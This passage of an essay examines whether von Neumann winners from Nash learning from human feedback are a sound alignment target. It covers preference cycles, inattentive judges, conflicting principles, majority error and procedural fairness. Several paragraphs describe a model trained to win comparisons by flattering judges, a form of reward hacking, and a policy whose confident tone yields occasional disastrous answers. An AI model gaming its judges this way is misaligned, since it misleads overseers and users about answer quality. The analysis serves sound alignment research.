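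The reply works better when nobody has to pick an outcome at random. Brandl and Brandt describe 100 delegates who must divide a budget between education, transport, health and the military. Majority preferences among three of the four proposed budgets form a cycle, and the rule blends those three in the ratio 1:1:4, which gives health 30% of the money and the military 18%. All the delegates get the same blended budget. A model that answers a million similar prompts also produces a blend across all its answers, but each user gets only one of them.

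### Whose cycle is it?

Halpern and colleagues write that in a cycle the lottery "records the unresolved disagreement". This is a reason to mix responses only if the cycle comes from disagreement, but studies of real preferences have found other causes, such as limited attention and errors by the judge.

Win rates alone can sometimes show that disagreement among consistent judges is not enough to explain a cycle. A judge with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so if all judges are consistent, the three win rates add up to at most 2. In the A, B, C example they add up to 2.1, so if every judge compared all three pairs, at least one in ten must have cyclic preferences. The cycle that Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used to test COMAL had win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which would require at least six in ten judges to have cyclic preferences.

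When the sum is 2 or less, the same win rates can arise in quite different ways. In the earlier example of limited attention, judges overlook accuracy when they compare A, the most accurate response, with C, the most polished. If A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time and C beats A 73% of the time, the von Neumann winner gives B a probability of 49%, and A and C about 26% each.

Attentive people could produce exactly these win rates if about 25% ranked the responses A, B, C, 36% ranked them B, C, A, 36% ranked them C, A, B, and the rest held other rankings. A mixture of responses is defensible for them. But the inattentive judges would mostly prefer A to both B and C if they noticed everything. The right policy for them is always to answer A, and the von Neumann winner answers A only about a quarter of the time.

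More votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases. Xing proves that, whatever the true values of the responses, some combination of attention and default tendencies would produce the observed votes. An even split, for example, may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", and argues that subtle misalignment falls in the second group.

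Sometimes the judges' instructions are incomplete. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial portion of preference data, the principles that should guide the choice conflict or favour neither response. A cycle in such data may mean only that nobody decided which principle comes first. Randomising among the responses would build that mistake into the policy, when the people who wrote the principles could fix it, just as they could give inattentive judges more time or replace a faulty judge model.

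### What a win leaves out

Even when the disagreement is real and training finds the exact equilibrium, a win shows only that the other response was worse. If every answer a model can give to a medical question is wrong, the von Neumann winner is the wrong answer that judges prefer to the others, or a mixture of several wrong answers. Judges who must choose between two responses can't reject both. Developers could include a refusal among the responses and see whether judges prefer it, but this helps only if judges can tell that the other answers are wrong.

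Comparisons also count every loss the same, however bad the answer. Suppose a policy gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in a hundred, and people prefer its other answers to a safe policy's 51% of the time. It wins 50.5% of comparisons. A model that could treat every prompt separately would drop the disastrous answers and keep the rest. But if the same habit, such as a confident tone, produces both the disasters and the narrow wins, the dangerous policy beats the safe one.

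A model trained to win comparisons is also rewarded for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. This does remove one source of error, the fitted reward, but the judge's weaknesses remain. Suppose that each response has a flattering version that does better than the plain one against every possible rival. The von Neumann winner then never gives a plain response, because replacing it with the flattering version would always raise the win rate. No rival can beat this policy, but only because rivals can do no better than flatter the judge too.

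### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in general to preferences as a target for alignment. Part of their critique supports NLHF. They argue that rational agents need not have preferences that fit a single utility function, so a group's preferences are not defective just because no score fits them. The rest applies to NLHF as much as to RLHF.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons and revise them as they learn and reflect. Some values also lack a common measure, so a person choosing between two careers may be unable to say that either is better or that they are equally good. A comparison can't represent this, because it records only a choice or a tie. A small pay rise in one career would settle an exact tie, but someone who can't compare the two may still be torn after the rise. Zhi-Xuan and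 colleagues think a good assistant would help such a person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. A policy that picks one career at random does not give the person this help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that researchers misdescribe what judges do. People who compare responses for RLHF are usually judging how well a response meets a standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they would enjoy themselves. Their choices are evidence about that standard, which is what the model should meet. For a general-purpose system, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, with details that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on.

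If judgments are evidence, a majority can be mistaken. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that when most judges are insensitive to antisemitic tropes or other forms of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. The von Neumann winner doesn't prevent this, because when one response beats every other by majority vote, the von Neumann winner is that response. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Copyright holders might deserve a veto, but counting users' comparisons would not give them one.

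However, appealing to standards does not end the disagreement. Razeghi argues that general principles rarely determine how to apply them in concrete cases, so someone still has to interpret them. Halpern and colleagues add that a written constitution for a model also comes from aggregating preferences, in this case over principles. People who disagree about responses will often disagree about principles too, and will need some way to settle that disagreement.

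### A fair way to settle disagreement

This suggests a more modest case for the von Neumann winner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves separate standards of rightness, which define what makes an outcome good, from the procedures people use to reach good outcomes. Winning comparisons may be a reasonable way to decide between answers when people can't agree, even if it is a poor definition of a good answer. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests a fair process of social deliberation as the source of such principles.

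None of these works defends the von Neumann winner, but it has some of the features that a fair procedure needs. It counts every judge equally, and it takes away the power of whoever sets the agenda, because the lottery doesn't depend on the order of votes. When preferences form a cycle, a chairperson who holds a series of votes can get any result by choosing their order. If A faces B first and the winner then faces C, C wins, and other orders produce A or B.

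Consent is harder to establish, because the judges don't vote on the rule or on who else gets a vote, and a quick choice between two responses falls well short of endorsement on reflection. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that RLHF doesn't give morally controversial outputs enough epistemic justification or political legitimacy. They conclude the same about crowdsourcing and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. They don't discuss NLHF, but replacing a score with an equilibrium changes only how developers count the votes, which gives people who never took part no new reason to accept the result.

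In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling view alignment as treating people's claims fairly, and they make the need for justification central. A user who asks why a neighbour got a different answer would have to be told that it was decided by a random draw. That explanation may be good enough if the question was which side of a political debate to present first, since supporters of each side have a claim to go first. It is inadequate if the user asked whether two drugs are safe together, because nobody has a claim that the answer should be yes.

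The procedural defence therefore depends on first deciding which answers are acceptable, and that decision can matter more than the vote. In the A, B, C example, ruling out C raises A's probability from one in six to one.
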